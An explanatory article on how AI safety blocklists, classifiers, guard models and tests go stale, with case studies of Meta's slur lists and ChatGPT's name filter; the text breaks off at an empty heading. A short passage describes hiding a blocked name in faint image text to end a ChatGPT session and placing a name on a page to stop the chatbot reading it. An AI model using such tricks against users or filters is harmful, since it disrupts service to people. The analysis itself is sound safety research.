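# Maintenance Debt in AI Safety Rules, Classifiers and Tests

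## What safety artifacts are and why they need upkeep

AI developers and online platforms try to prevent harm with safety artifacts, which are tools that people wrote or built at a particular date. There are four main kinds. A blocklist is a list of words, names or other items that trigger automatic blocking. For example, a chat service may reject any message that contains one of several hundred slurs. A policy is a written set of rules, such as a platform's definition of hate speech, with its exceptions for news reporting. A classifier is a model that scores or labels content. A guard model is a language model used as a classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. An evaluation suite is a set of tests and the code that scores them. The tests might be a few hundred dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse.

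Any of these can stop working as intended while still in use. When people invent a new slur or a company rewrites its rules, last year's list and classifier keep running unchanged. Maintenance debt is the upkeep an artifact needs but has not had, plus the problems that build up in the meantime.

### How the artifacts depend on one another

The policy usually comes first. Annotators use it to label examples, engineers train a classifier on those labels, and testers compare the classifier's outputs with further labels made under the same policy. A blocklist also depends on the policy, because somebody used its rules to decide which words to ban. When the policy's owners change a clause, the labels, classifier, tests and blocklist are all out of date until somebody redoes the work.

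Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured the effect of one such change on three published classifiers. They added a policy clause that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful yet. Two of the classifiers had been trained only on labels for harmful content. On one dataset, they caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they were trained on. The third classifier, WildGuard, had been trained on examples of the new clause and caught 91% of the cases. The clause was evidently learnable, and the other two classifiers lacked the labels for it.

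Guard models like Llama Guard need new training data and retraining whenever the policy or subject area changes, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) points out. It could take less work to give the model the current policy along with each item, so that developers can edit the text instead of retraining the model. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on images, where the right decision about the same picture can depend on the rules. Existing models often recognised the risky content but did not reliably follow the changed rule.

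Tests also become outdated when the policy they are based on does. Sandoval and Topcu judged correctness by having another language model apply the written policy. Its labels matched human labels on 92% to 93% of items. That is a reasonable standard, but the labels are also derived from the policy text. If the policy is out of date, a classifier that is out of date in the same way will still pass.

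### Counting the errors

A classifier or blocklist can flag acceptable content, which is a false positive, or let harmful content through, which is a false negative. False positives lower precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. False negatives lower recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged.

The invented figures below describe a classifier on a platform with 10,000 posts a day. The second column shows the classifier a year later, after users have coined new slang for an old kind of abuse. It misses all 100 posts that use the slang.

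| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged (true positives) | 160 | 160 |
| Harmful posts missed (false negatives) | 40 | 140 |
| Harmless posts flagged (false positives) | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts passed (true negatives) | 9,720 | 9,620 |
| All posts flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Precision | 160 / 240 = 67% | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| Recall | 160 / 200 = 80% | 160 / 300 = 53% |

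Recall has dropped by a third, but the number of flagged posts and the precision are unchanged, so a moderator who reviews only flagged posts would see no difference from the year before. To measure recall, somebody has to hand-label a sample of the posts that passed, which is slow when harmful posts are rare.

### Three sources of decay

The first source is change in the models around the artifact. Some safety classifiers take as their input a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. If the developer updates the language model, these numbers change, but the classifier was trained on the old ones. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such an update with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, then altered the embeddings of the test comments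 without retraining the classifier. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from about 85% to 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing.

The researchers got that result by applying artificial disturbances, not by swapping in a real new version of the model, a limit they acknowledge. They describe the damaging shift as a turn of about one degree, but by their own formula for random noise, a disturbance of the stated size in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a turn of roughly thirty degrees. The experiment is good evidence of what a large shift does to a classifier that nobody retrains, but it doesn't show how far real updates move the embeddings.

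Users and their language are the second source. People coin terms, change the subject, or look for wordings that get past the filter. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this by adding ten unfamiliar categories of harm, one at a time, to the traffic screened by an older guard model, Llama-Guard-3. Rates of missed harm ranged from 10% to 41%, while rates of wrongful blocking never exceeded 7%. At least in this simulation, new material mostly led to missed harm, which is the kind of error the moderator in the table cannot see.

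The third source is the outside world, including the law. A legislature may ban a type of content that a platform's policy doesn't cover, and adding a clause for it then creates the same problem down the chain as any other added clause. A rule can also become wrong even though nobody has changed it. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, describe such a rule from their work on software for rescue drones. It required a recalled drone to return to its takeoff coordinates, which was sensible until the rescuers asked to launch drones from a boat. The boat might move during the flight, and a drone that followed the rule would then land in the river. The team caught the problem because it repeated its hazard analysis at the start of every development cycle, and it rewrote the rule to name a safe landing place on the bank.

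Developers who plan for upkeep watch for much the same events. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, lists four triggers for reviewing the defence's rules: new functions in the agent, newly observed attacks, shifts in the traffic, and errors that a reviewer has confirmed. Such planning seems unusual. *LiSA* (2026) says that guardrails are typically finished before deployment and stay largely fixed in use, and that failures in the field are sparse and developers learn of them through occasional user reports.

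### Why decay is often silent

An outdated safety artifact gives the same kind of output as a current one. A blocklist returns "no match" both when a message is harmless and when the list is too old to include the harmful term. A classifier also reports its confidence, but this can stay high when the content is unfamiliar. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy fell to about 52%, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

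Such a classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. It labels text "toxic" if the total is above zero and "not toxic" if it is below, with higher confidence the further the total is from zero. Noise in the embedding pushes many totals across zero, which flips the verdicts, but it does not pull the totals towards zero, so confidence does not drop. The confidence figure measures the distance from a boundary that engineers fitted to old data. Larger guard models have a related fault even without drift. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, and that their confidence was especially unreliable under attack.

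Counting blocks does not help either because, as Sandoval and Topcu note, harm that the classifier misses passes through and doesn't change the block count (see the table). Their monitor estimates the classifier's error rate from its internal state, without fresh labels. It detected all ten simulated campaigns, but at the median first alarm the new material already made up 11.5% of the traffic, a very large share for one kind of abuse on a real platform. Over-blocking is easier to notice because people whose harmless posts are blocked have a reason to complain.

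### From technical debt to AI safety debt

Software engineers have described postponed upkeep as debt since 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham reported on a program for managing investment portfolios. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992). A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham described the debt as the gap between the program and what its makers have since come to understand. He rejected many readers' view that the metaphor allowed them to write bad code now and tidy it later.

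The correction matters for safety artifacts because it means that careful work can fall into debt too. A blocklist may have been excellent when it was finished, but a gap opens as the world changes. This can happen without anyone noticing, whereas Cunningham's programmers knew about the gap in the portfolio program because it opened as they learned more.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to apply the idea to machine learning. They argue that learned systems need all the upkeep of ordinary code and have further problems of their own. A model's inputs interact, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Other teams may build on a model's output without telling its owners. The paper calls these teams undeclared consumers, and they make any later change to the model risky, even an improvement. Engineers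 often set by hand the score above which a system acts, for example to mark an email as spam, and that threshold may be wrong once the model has trained on new data. Leaving old parts in a system is also hazardous. The paper's example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system.

The term "safety debt" comes from work on rescue drones by Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, who use it for the safety obligations that a team leaves unmet to get a working release out. Their software could fly several drones at once before it could reliably keep them three metres apart. To continue field tests, the team deliberately postponed collision avoidance, recorded it as a debt, and adopted a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap.

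Research on the subject has since grown, mostly on the engineering of whole AI systems. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted 31 types of debt into seven classes by root cause, from data and code to documentation and testing. They linked these types to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and they stress that many stay hidden until something fails. None of the seven classes is specifically for content rules or blocklists.

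The nearest established term for the upkeep of safety artifacts is "AI safety debt". *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) defines it as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between an AI system's current safety approach and the one it needs. The paper proposes recording each gap on a "debt card". The term is broader than maintenance debt because it also covers safeguards that nobody has built yet.

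The classifier in the table illustrates the three parts of such a debt. The principal is the work needed to close the gap today, which means collecting posts with the new slang, labelling them, retraining the classifier and testing it again. Interest is the extra work that delay creates, as moderators clean up by hand and more teams come to rely on the faulty output. Exposure is the harm that can happen while the gap stays open, in this case another 100 abusive posts a day reaching their targets.

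Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than the ordinary technical kind:

- The capabilities of AI systems and the settings in which people use them shift unpredictably, so a team cannot plan its repairs far ahead.
- Closing a gap may require the solution of an open scientific problem. A programmer who postpones a rewrite generally knows that a rewrite is possible.
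- The harm falls largely on third parties.
- Adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap. Untidy code slows its owners down, but it does not usually have an opponent.

### Where the metaphor fails

*Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) lists three properties that a financial debt usually has: the lender wants the money back, the borrower pays interest, and a borrower who cannot repay faces a severe consequence such as bankruptcy. Of these, only interest applies well to safety artifacts.

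Unlike financial debt, maintenance debt has no lender and no known balance. A team that skips the yearly review of its blocklist saves some hours, but nobody will remind it that the review is overdue. Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt offers no strict metric that a team could track over time. They also warn that working quickly doesn't prove that a team has little debt, because the full burden appears only later. The debt is even harder to measure for a classifier, because its owners can't estimate the repair work until they know what the classifier misses, and finding that out is a large part of the upkeep.

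Skipped maintenance also harms people who weren't responsible for it. Cunningham's programmers suffered from their own unfinished code, which gave them a reason to fix it. When a classifier goes stale, the first people harmed are those who receive a threat it missed or whose harmless post it removed. This looks like the most serious of the three failures, because it removes the maintainers' ordinary motive to fix the problem.

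Schmid (2013), in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, thought the metaphor had brought the field attention and made communication easier, but had also sidetracked some of its research. InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014) recounts how the programmer Steve Freeman, crediting Chris Matts, used a different financial metaphor, comparing messy code to an option sold without cover. The seller collects a fee at once and profits if the buyer never uses the option, but otherwise owes an amount that nobody could have fixed in advance. Debt remains the better comparison for upkeep, which grows with delay. Exposure to attack is more like the option, because a gap in a filter may do no harm for years, until an attacker finds it and chooses when to use it.

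## Blocklists: how entries go out of date

A blocklist entry keeps matching the same letters even when the word's meaning changes. The entry is stale once people stop using the word in the way that justified listing it. A list can also be out of date because it lacks a word that has since become abusive.

The best-documented examples are the slur lists of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its wider recommendations.

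### How a word gets onto Meta's slur lists

Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes a separate list for each "market", meaning a region or community, because countries that share a language often have different slurs. Regional teams study how people use a word locally, and how common it is and what it means on Meta's platforms. They must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain the word. Policy teams then compare the evidence with Meta's definition of a slur. Since May 2023, that definition has covered words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion.

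Once a word is listed, software can search for it and either send the post to a moderator or remove it automatically. People are still allowed to use a slur about themselves, report that somebody else used it, condemn it, or use the word in a harmless second sense. If the context is unclear, moderators lean towards treating the post as a violation. Operational and regional teams are supposed to review the list once a year and decide whether each word is still offensive enough to stay. Regional teams can also propose changes between reviews.

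Fifty posts are enough to show that people use a word as an insult, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If half of all posts containing the word are harmless, a random sample of 50 will put the harmless share between 36% and 64% about 19 times in 20. Meta's page doesn't specify what share must be abusive before a word qualifies, and it sets no minimum sample for the yearly audit. The sample also comes from a single period, which is a weakness with political slang because its meaning can change from one election to the next.

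### "Tugeges" in Kenya

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* follows one entry from listing to removal. "Tugeges" comes from Kikuyu, the language of Kenya's largest ethnic group, and describes people so confused that they gape. During the 2022 general election, Kenyans widely used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

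By then the word's meaning was already changing. Experts told the Board that in recent years it had broadened to mean anyone, of any ethnic group, who votes out of blind loyalty. In September 2023, Kenya's official cohesion agency said it had no plans to ban "tugeges" as hate speech. In June 2024, the agency warned that the term was hurtful and demeaning but left it out of its hate speech lexicon.

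In February 2025 a Facebook user commented on a post about a politician's endorsement of a rival. The comment dismissed the politician's statement as meant for "tugeges", meaning his own supporters, and said the endorsement itself was aimed at an audience outside Kenya. Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account, and a moderator rejected the appeal. The Board took the case and in June asked Meta about the word's listing. Meta investigated, found that people now also aimed the word at politicians because of their political role, and delisted the word in July. Meta restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it.

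The entry had been on the list for 18 months, long enough for at least one yearly audit, so either nobody audited the Swahili list in 2024 or the auditors kept the word. The 2025 audit began in July, just after Meta had removed it. Meta told the Oversight Board that the frequency of audits depends on how it allocates resources, including regional expertise, which is a weaker commitment than the "annual audit" on its public page. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely less on automated enforcement of its hate speech rules, but it kept automatic removal running in Kenya ahead of the 2027 elections, so a bad entry could take down posts there with no moderator involved.

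"Tugeges" may never have been a good entry. The Board thought the word could have qualified as a slur in 2022, arguably should not have qualified in January 2024, when the entry took effect, and should not have qualified by February 2025. If the January 2024 judgement is right, Meta took so long to act on the 2022 usage that the entry was out of date from the start. A faster audit would have ended the damage sooner, but to prevent it Meta would have needed more recent evidence when it added the word.

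### "İngiliz uşağı" in Turkey

The Turkish phrase "İngiliz uşağı" means "servant of the British" and accuses someone of working for foreign interests. On 8 February 2023, two days after earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, a former member of parliament from the ruling party shouted it at Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's opposition mayor, who was visiting a damaged city. Three independent news outlets posted video of it. Meta removed all three posts, which by then had more than 1.1 million views, because the phrase was on its slur list. Meta also stopped one outlet's account from posting for 24 hours and another's from livestreaming for three days.

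These posts received far more human review than the Kenyan comment. According to the Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023), each one went through several moderators, an extra round of review designed to catch mistakes, and an appeal. In two cases, one of three moderators voted to leave the post up but was outvoted, and every later round ended in removal. The moderators were applying the list as it stood. Extra review can catch a moderator who misapplies a list, but it is poorly suited to catching an error in the list itself.

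Meta looked at the cases again because the Board had selected them, and it restored the posts on 28 March. It separately removed the phrase from its Turkish list in April, a month before the national elections, as part of an annual audit that began in January. The audit worked here, but it took up to four months, and the account restrictions had expired long before it finished.

Meta and the Board describe the error differently. Meta says in *Videos Criticizing a Turkish Government Official’s Response to the Turkey Earthquake* (2023) that the phrase "is not currently used as a slur", which implies that it once was. The Board found that the phrase had historically served as political criticism and did not attack anyone for a protected characteristic, so on its account the entry was wrong from the start. Auditors need to check whether each entry was correct when it was added, as well as whether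 the word's use has changed since.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

In August 2023, after the Turkish case, the Board asked Meta to speed up its audits in countries with elections in the following months and to remove terms it had listed by mistake. It also asked to see which terms Meta removed in each market. In its October reply, Meta agreed to give those countries priority "where time and resources allow" and said pilots had begun. By June 2025, Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) described extra audits around elections and crises as part of the company's normal process. "Tugeges" was still on the Swahili list that month, although campaigning for Kenya's 2027 election had already started.

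The Board's next request followed the opposite error, a missing entry. The Polish word "murzyn", for a Black person, was once widely thought neutral. In 2020 the Polish Language Council advised that it was archaic and pejorative, and the main dictionaries have since marked it as offensive. Meta considered listing it in 2023 but decided against it, reasoning that the word had historically been neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority found that the word was a slur and told Meta to list it. A minority argued that an offensive word is not necessarily a slur under Meta's definition, which they believed requires clearer evidence that the word itself excludes and intimidates people. The Board also asked Meta to consult affected groups and civil society whenever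 it audits its lists.

Meta classed the Polish word "murzyn" as a proxy term, a word that stands in for a protected group. An attack on "murzyni" now counts as an attack on Black people, but the word alone doesn't trigger removal.

Progress on consultation has been slower. In a March 2026 report, Meta said it had started a process to involve outside groups in the next audit and had asked partner organisations in high-risk countries to suggest terms to add. It planned to consult them about contested terms later. Starting with additions is understandable, since partner groups see abuse that Meta misses, but it will tend to make the lists longer. The Board said it would consider its request fulfilled when Meta rewrote the public page about its audits. In August 2026 that page was still dated 12 August 2022. The Board repeated the request in its Kenyan decision of December 2025, but Meta's *Comment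 on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) addressed a different recommendation, about letting users correct their own posts.

Meta has a stricter check for its banks of images and videos found to break its rules than for its slur lists. Its software looks for copies of the banked items, and when one item suddenly matches a very large number of posts, the system pauses enforcement on it for a review. If nobody finishes the review within the target time, enforcement stops for good. A doubtful word on a slur list, by contrast, stays until somebody removes it. The Board has asked for similar spike detection, and for regular audits, for the symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing whether either was feasible.

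An owner may also know that an entry is faulty and still take years to change it. "Shaheed" is an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", but it has several other meanings. Meta removed any post that applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. By Meta's estimate, the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta began reassessing the rule in 2020 but could not agree internally, as NDTV reported, so it asked the Oversight Board for advice in 2023. The Board called for an end to the blanket ban in March 2024, and Meta agreed that July, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024).

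Meta narrowed the rule rather than dropping it. It now removes such posts when they also show a weapon, state an intention to use or carry one, or refer to an attack that Meta has designated, unless they report, discuss or condemn the matter. As of March 2026, moderators had the new instructions, but the public rules did not yet reflect them. Meta took four years to fix its most heavily used entry, so inattention can't fully explain stale lists, and some entries stay because the people responsible disagree.

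### Valid entries with badly enforced exceptions

A wrongful removal doesn't prove that the entry behind it is stale. In June 2026 the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) dealt with five posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs:

- In Greece, a drag performer used an insult for gay men about themselves in a podcast clip.
- In Germany, a man filming himself in Berlin used the Turkish equivalent about himself.
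- In Ecuador, a user affectionately called a friend "cholo", historically an insult for Indigenous and mixed-race people.
- In the United States, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's lyrics with an insult for white people in place of the original slur.
- In India, a video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste insult.

Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them. Its rules already allowed slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, so they should have stayed up. Meta accepts in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that the removals were errors.

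A useful test is whether deleting the entry would be the right repair. Deleting the Greek insult would be wrong, because people still use the word to attack gay men and those attacks would get through. Meta instead needs moderators and software that recognise the exception. The Board therefore asked Meta to measure enforcement errors better and speed up its review of appeals that rely on an exception. It did not ask Meta to delist any of the words. Delisting was the right repair for "tugeges", however, because no exception would have covered the user's comment, which was neither about himself nor a report of somebody else's words.

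"Cholo" and "chamar" are closer to the boundary. According to the Oversight Board, Dalit communities in India have reclaimed "chamar" over the past decade and now use it widely with pride. If that continues, moderators will need the exception for most of the posts they see, and the entry will become a poor guide to abuse even though it still catches some. A platform can only measure this by sampling the matches and counting how many fall under the exception. The Board's cases aren't a representative sample, because they come from users who were wronged and persistent enough to appeal.

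### ChatGPT's list of names

Unlike Meta's lists, the blocklist that users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT discovered in late November 2024 had no published process. ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which indicates that the block was in a filter around ChatGPT and not in the model.

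The best-documented entry is Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and the matter ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first ran into the block on his name in mid-2023. OpenAI publicly explained only the block on "David Mayer", telling *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It had lifted that block by 3 December 2024, when the other five blocks were still in place.

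The reasons given for the remaining entries are inferred. Turley had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. No public complaint by Zittrain or Faber explains why they were blocked, and Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter was known to have originated in the Hood settlement. His evidence for the Hood entry is good, though circumstantial, but it doesn't cover all six names.

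OpenAI added the Hood entry because a model from early 2023 had made a false statement about him. The filter was still running a year and a half later, after the company had released newer models. A newer model might have described Hood correctly, but ChatGPT's users could not find out because the filter cut off every answer that named him. Blocking every answer in this way hides any evidence that an entry is no longer needed. OpenAI could have checked by periodically asking its unfiltered models about Hood.

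The block also affected people who had nothing to do with the original complaint. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could end a user's session by hiding the name in faint type inside an image. A website owner could probably have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

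### Inherited lists and dead rules

Some blocklists are reused for purposes far from their original one. The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" began at the stock photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Google researchers later used it to build C4, a very large collection of web text for training language models, and discarded every page that contained any listed word. A false positive that would remove only one suggestion from a search box removed a whole page from C4.

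In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the documents the filter had removed. Only about 31% of those they sampled fell into clusters that were largely sexual. The others included medical, legal and political text. The filter also removed 42% of the documents they classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. Much of this was a bad fit from the start rather than decay. It becomes maintenance debt because the list's original owners have no reason to fix it for someone else's use. The undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues describe cause the same problem in machine learning systems.

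Researchers have rarely measured how many entries on an old blocklist still do anything, but they have done so for ad blockers. Ad blockers use lists of rules to recognise advertisements and tracking code. Volunteers add new rules as advertisers change their methods, but seldom remove old ones. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) applied the most popular list, EasyList, to 10,000 websites and found that about 90% of its rules for blocking web requests gave no benefit in common browsing. Some of those rules might still matter on rarely visited sites, so 90% is an upper estimate of the share that could safely be removed.

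A dead rule matches nothing, so it removes nothing wrongly, but it slows the software and makes the list harder for people to check. The stale slur "tugeges" was harmful because it was still matching. When reviewers are scarce, they should therefore start with the entries that match most often rather than the oldest ones.

### What a late audit costs

In a hypothetical example, a platform adds a word to its blocklist and removes all 10,000 posts that match it each month. At first, 20% of those posts are harmless. As people's use of the word changes, the harmless share rises by 2.5 percentage points a month until it reaches 80% in month 24.

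| | Months 1 to 12 | Months 13 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless share of matches | 22.5% to 50% | 52.5% to 80% |
| Average harmless share | 36.25% | 66.25% |
| Wrongful removals | 43,500 | 79,500 |
| Rightful removals | 76,500 | 40,500 |

Delisting the word at the end of month 12 avoids 79,500 wrongful removals and gives up 40,500 rightful ones. If leaving up an abusive post does as much harm as removing a harmless one, delisting is clearly right. If it does more than about 1.96 times as much harm (79,500 divided by 40,500), keeping the word for the whole second year is better than delisting it at month 12. If it does three times as much harm, the best date for delisting is the end of month 22, when the harmless share reaches 75%.

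The timing of a yearly audit also affects how many posts the platform wrongly removes. Suppose the platform delists a word once half its matches are harmless, and the audit falls at the end of month 11, when the share is 47.5%. The word then stays on the list until the next audit at the end of month 23, and the platform wrongly removes another 76,500 posts in between. A small sample adds uncertainty, since the margin of error with 50 posts is about 14 points, equivalent to more than five months of drift in either direction.

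Real usage is less regular than this. The blocklist entry for the Turkish phrase caused harm in the weeks after an earthquake, when a single video drew a million views. An audit finished before an election or another predictable surge in usage may be worth several audits at quieter times, which supports the Board's request for audits timed to elections.

### Reasons to keep an old entry

The calculation depends on the weight given to a missed post, which could be very high for some words. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, about 1,200 people died in violence that hate speech and ethnic incitement had helped to fuel. A platform that fears a repeat may reasonably accept many wrongful removals to stop one effective call to violence. The Oversight Board accepted this reasoning for automated enforcement in Kenya generally, but not for "tugeges", because it saw no sign that every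 use of the word led to harm. The risk of severe harm justifies keeping an entry only if the word distinguishes dangerous posts from others reasonably well.

Words can also regain an old meaning. Experts told the Board that "murzyn" had negative connotations before the 20th century, when it could mean a slave, that many people later came to see it as neutral, and that it then became widely recognised as offensive again. "Tugeges" could become an ethnic insult again during the 2027 campaign, and Meta would then have to gather new evidence and repeat the designation process while the abuse continued. This risk is a good reason to keep a delisted word's record, with the evidence for and against it, but a weaker reason to keep removing posts that use the word in the meantime.

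A platform can monitor a word without deleting every post that contains it. It can send matches to a moderator, require a second sign of harm, as Meta now does with "shaheed", or ask users to reconsider. Meta has tried the last option by notifying users that a post might break the rules and letting them delete it before any penalty. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users deleted the post more than 20% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many of the deleted posts were abusive, and some people may have withdrawn harmless ones to avoid a penalty. Still, users decide whether to delete their posts, and a mistaken entry leads to a warning instead of a removed post and a strike.

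## Platform content rules: frequent revision and its effects

Platforms publish their content rules under names such as "community guidelines" and revise them often. Policy churn is this repeated revision and its effects on whatever people built on the earlier text. A change to a written rule can affect every post on a subject, whereas removing a word from a slur list affects only the posts that contain it.

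### How often the rules change

The Platform Governance Archive, hosted by the University of Bremen, collects dated copies of platforms' policies. It began in 2021 with four platforms and later grew to 79 policies from 18 platforms, according to HIIG, the German research institute that created it. Researchers who used the archive counted 126 policy changes at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube between 2007 and early 2021, or roughly nine, six and three a year. They counted only substantial changes, but included terms of service and privacy policies as well as community guidelines, so the Facebook and Twitter totals overstate how often the content rules changed. YouTube's total excludes its communityguidelines, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

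In *Shifting platform values in community guidelines*, Chan, Su and Shore (2023) collected 25,641 archived copies of TikTok's US guidelines from December 2018 to March 2022, many of them duplicates. They recorded which of eight values, such as safety or privacy, each sentence expressed, and which values appeared together. Counting a new version only when this pattern of values changed, they found 15 distinct versions in 39 months, about one every 11 weeks. The revision of 8 January 2020 lengthened the text from 618 words to 2,001.

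Part of that growth was reorganisation. The older text already discouraged spam, fake engagement and misleading content, which the new text grouped under the heading "Integrity and authenticity". In December 2020 TikTok made a revision that mattered more for enforcement, in which it stated that it could make some content harder to find instead of removing it. By March 2022 the rules had a section on videos that could stay up but were ineligible for recommendation. A classifier trained on posts labelled "keep" or "remove" has no label for this third outcome.

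On Reddit, volunteer moderators write separate rules for each community, or subreddit. For *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) copied the rules of 56 subreddits every week or two for seven and a half months. Edits affected fewer than 0.93% of rules a week, and many only changed a capital letter or a full stop. A few changed what people could post. For example, r/antiwork replaced a rule against politicians and CEOs with one against politicians, employers, landlords and police officers. If 0.93% of rules changed each week at random, about 38% would change at least once in a year.

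Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, found much more change in the rules of 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. They used a language model to sort rules into 12 categories and counted a "replacement" when the mix of categories changed by at least half between one archived copy and the next. They found 2,691 replacements, about one for every three pairs of successive copies.

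That measure is sensitive in small rulebooks, where a subreddit with one rule that adds two more counts as having replaced its rules. The archive also holds fewer than five copies per subreddit on average, so a single step between copies can contain many months of edits. The language model matched the human coders' majority verdict on only 67% of rules in a test, so it could put a slightly reworded rule in a new category, which would count as a change. Rewording that leaves a rule in the same category isn't counted. For classifier maintainers, the weekly count by Ye and colleagues is the better guide to how often to check the text, while the longer record gives a rough idea of how much a rulebook can change if nobody checks for years.

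### What drives revision

Researchers have measured one cause of policy changes, bad publicity. The team that counted the 252 changes at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube compared them with 19,560 articles from 26 American and British news outlets. A language model classified about a third of the articles as critical of the platform. The researchers then added up the critical coverage since a platform's last policy change and estimated how the total affected the rate of further changes.

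Each extra unit of critical coverage was associated with a 6% higher rate of policy change, after controlling for total news volume, coverage of regulation and competitors' recent changes. The effect was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted about 32 weeks. Policy changes didn't lead to more critical coverage in the following month, so the revisions are less likely to have caused the criticism. A problem on the platform could still have caused both the criticism and the revisions. The researchers also didn't examine what the changes said, so a platform that rewrote its privacy policy after a harassment scandal would count as responsive.

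Growth is another cause of rule changes. Van Koevering and colleagues found that larger subreddits were more likely to adopt every type of rule they studied, whether or not similar communities already had it. *Rule Development in Online Communities Amidst Growth and Generative AI*, which covers more than 5,000 subreddits over one year, links rule changes more closely to how fast a community is growing than to its size. The two results concern different outcomes, but in either case rules written for a small community may not suit a larger one. New technology also creates work for moderators, who began writing rules about AI-generated posts that they had never needed before.

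Reddit's decisions can make subreddits more or less likely to adopt certain rules. When Reddit redesigned its site in May 2018, subreddits became much more likely to adopt rules on politics and voting. After Reddit banned a series of communities in June 2020, subreddits became less likely to copy one another's rules on hate speech and harassment. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that moderators had less need for such rules once Reddit was enforcing its own.

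Rulebooks also tend to grow. Subreddits moved from lighter to heavier styles of regulation 1,160 times, and from heavier to lighter 796 times. Reddy (2023), in *Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities*, found that most groups of subreddits added fewer rules as they aged, but found no such clear decline in changes to existing rules. Older communities may therefore still have to maintain their rules after they stop adding new ones.

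### How platforms announce changes

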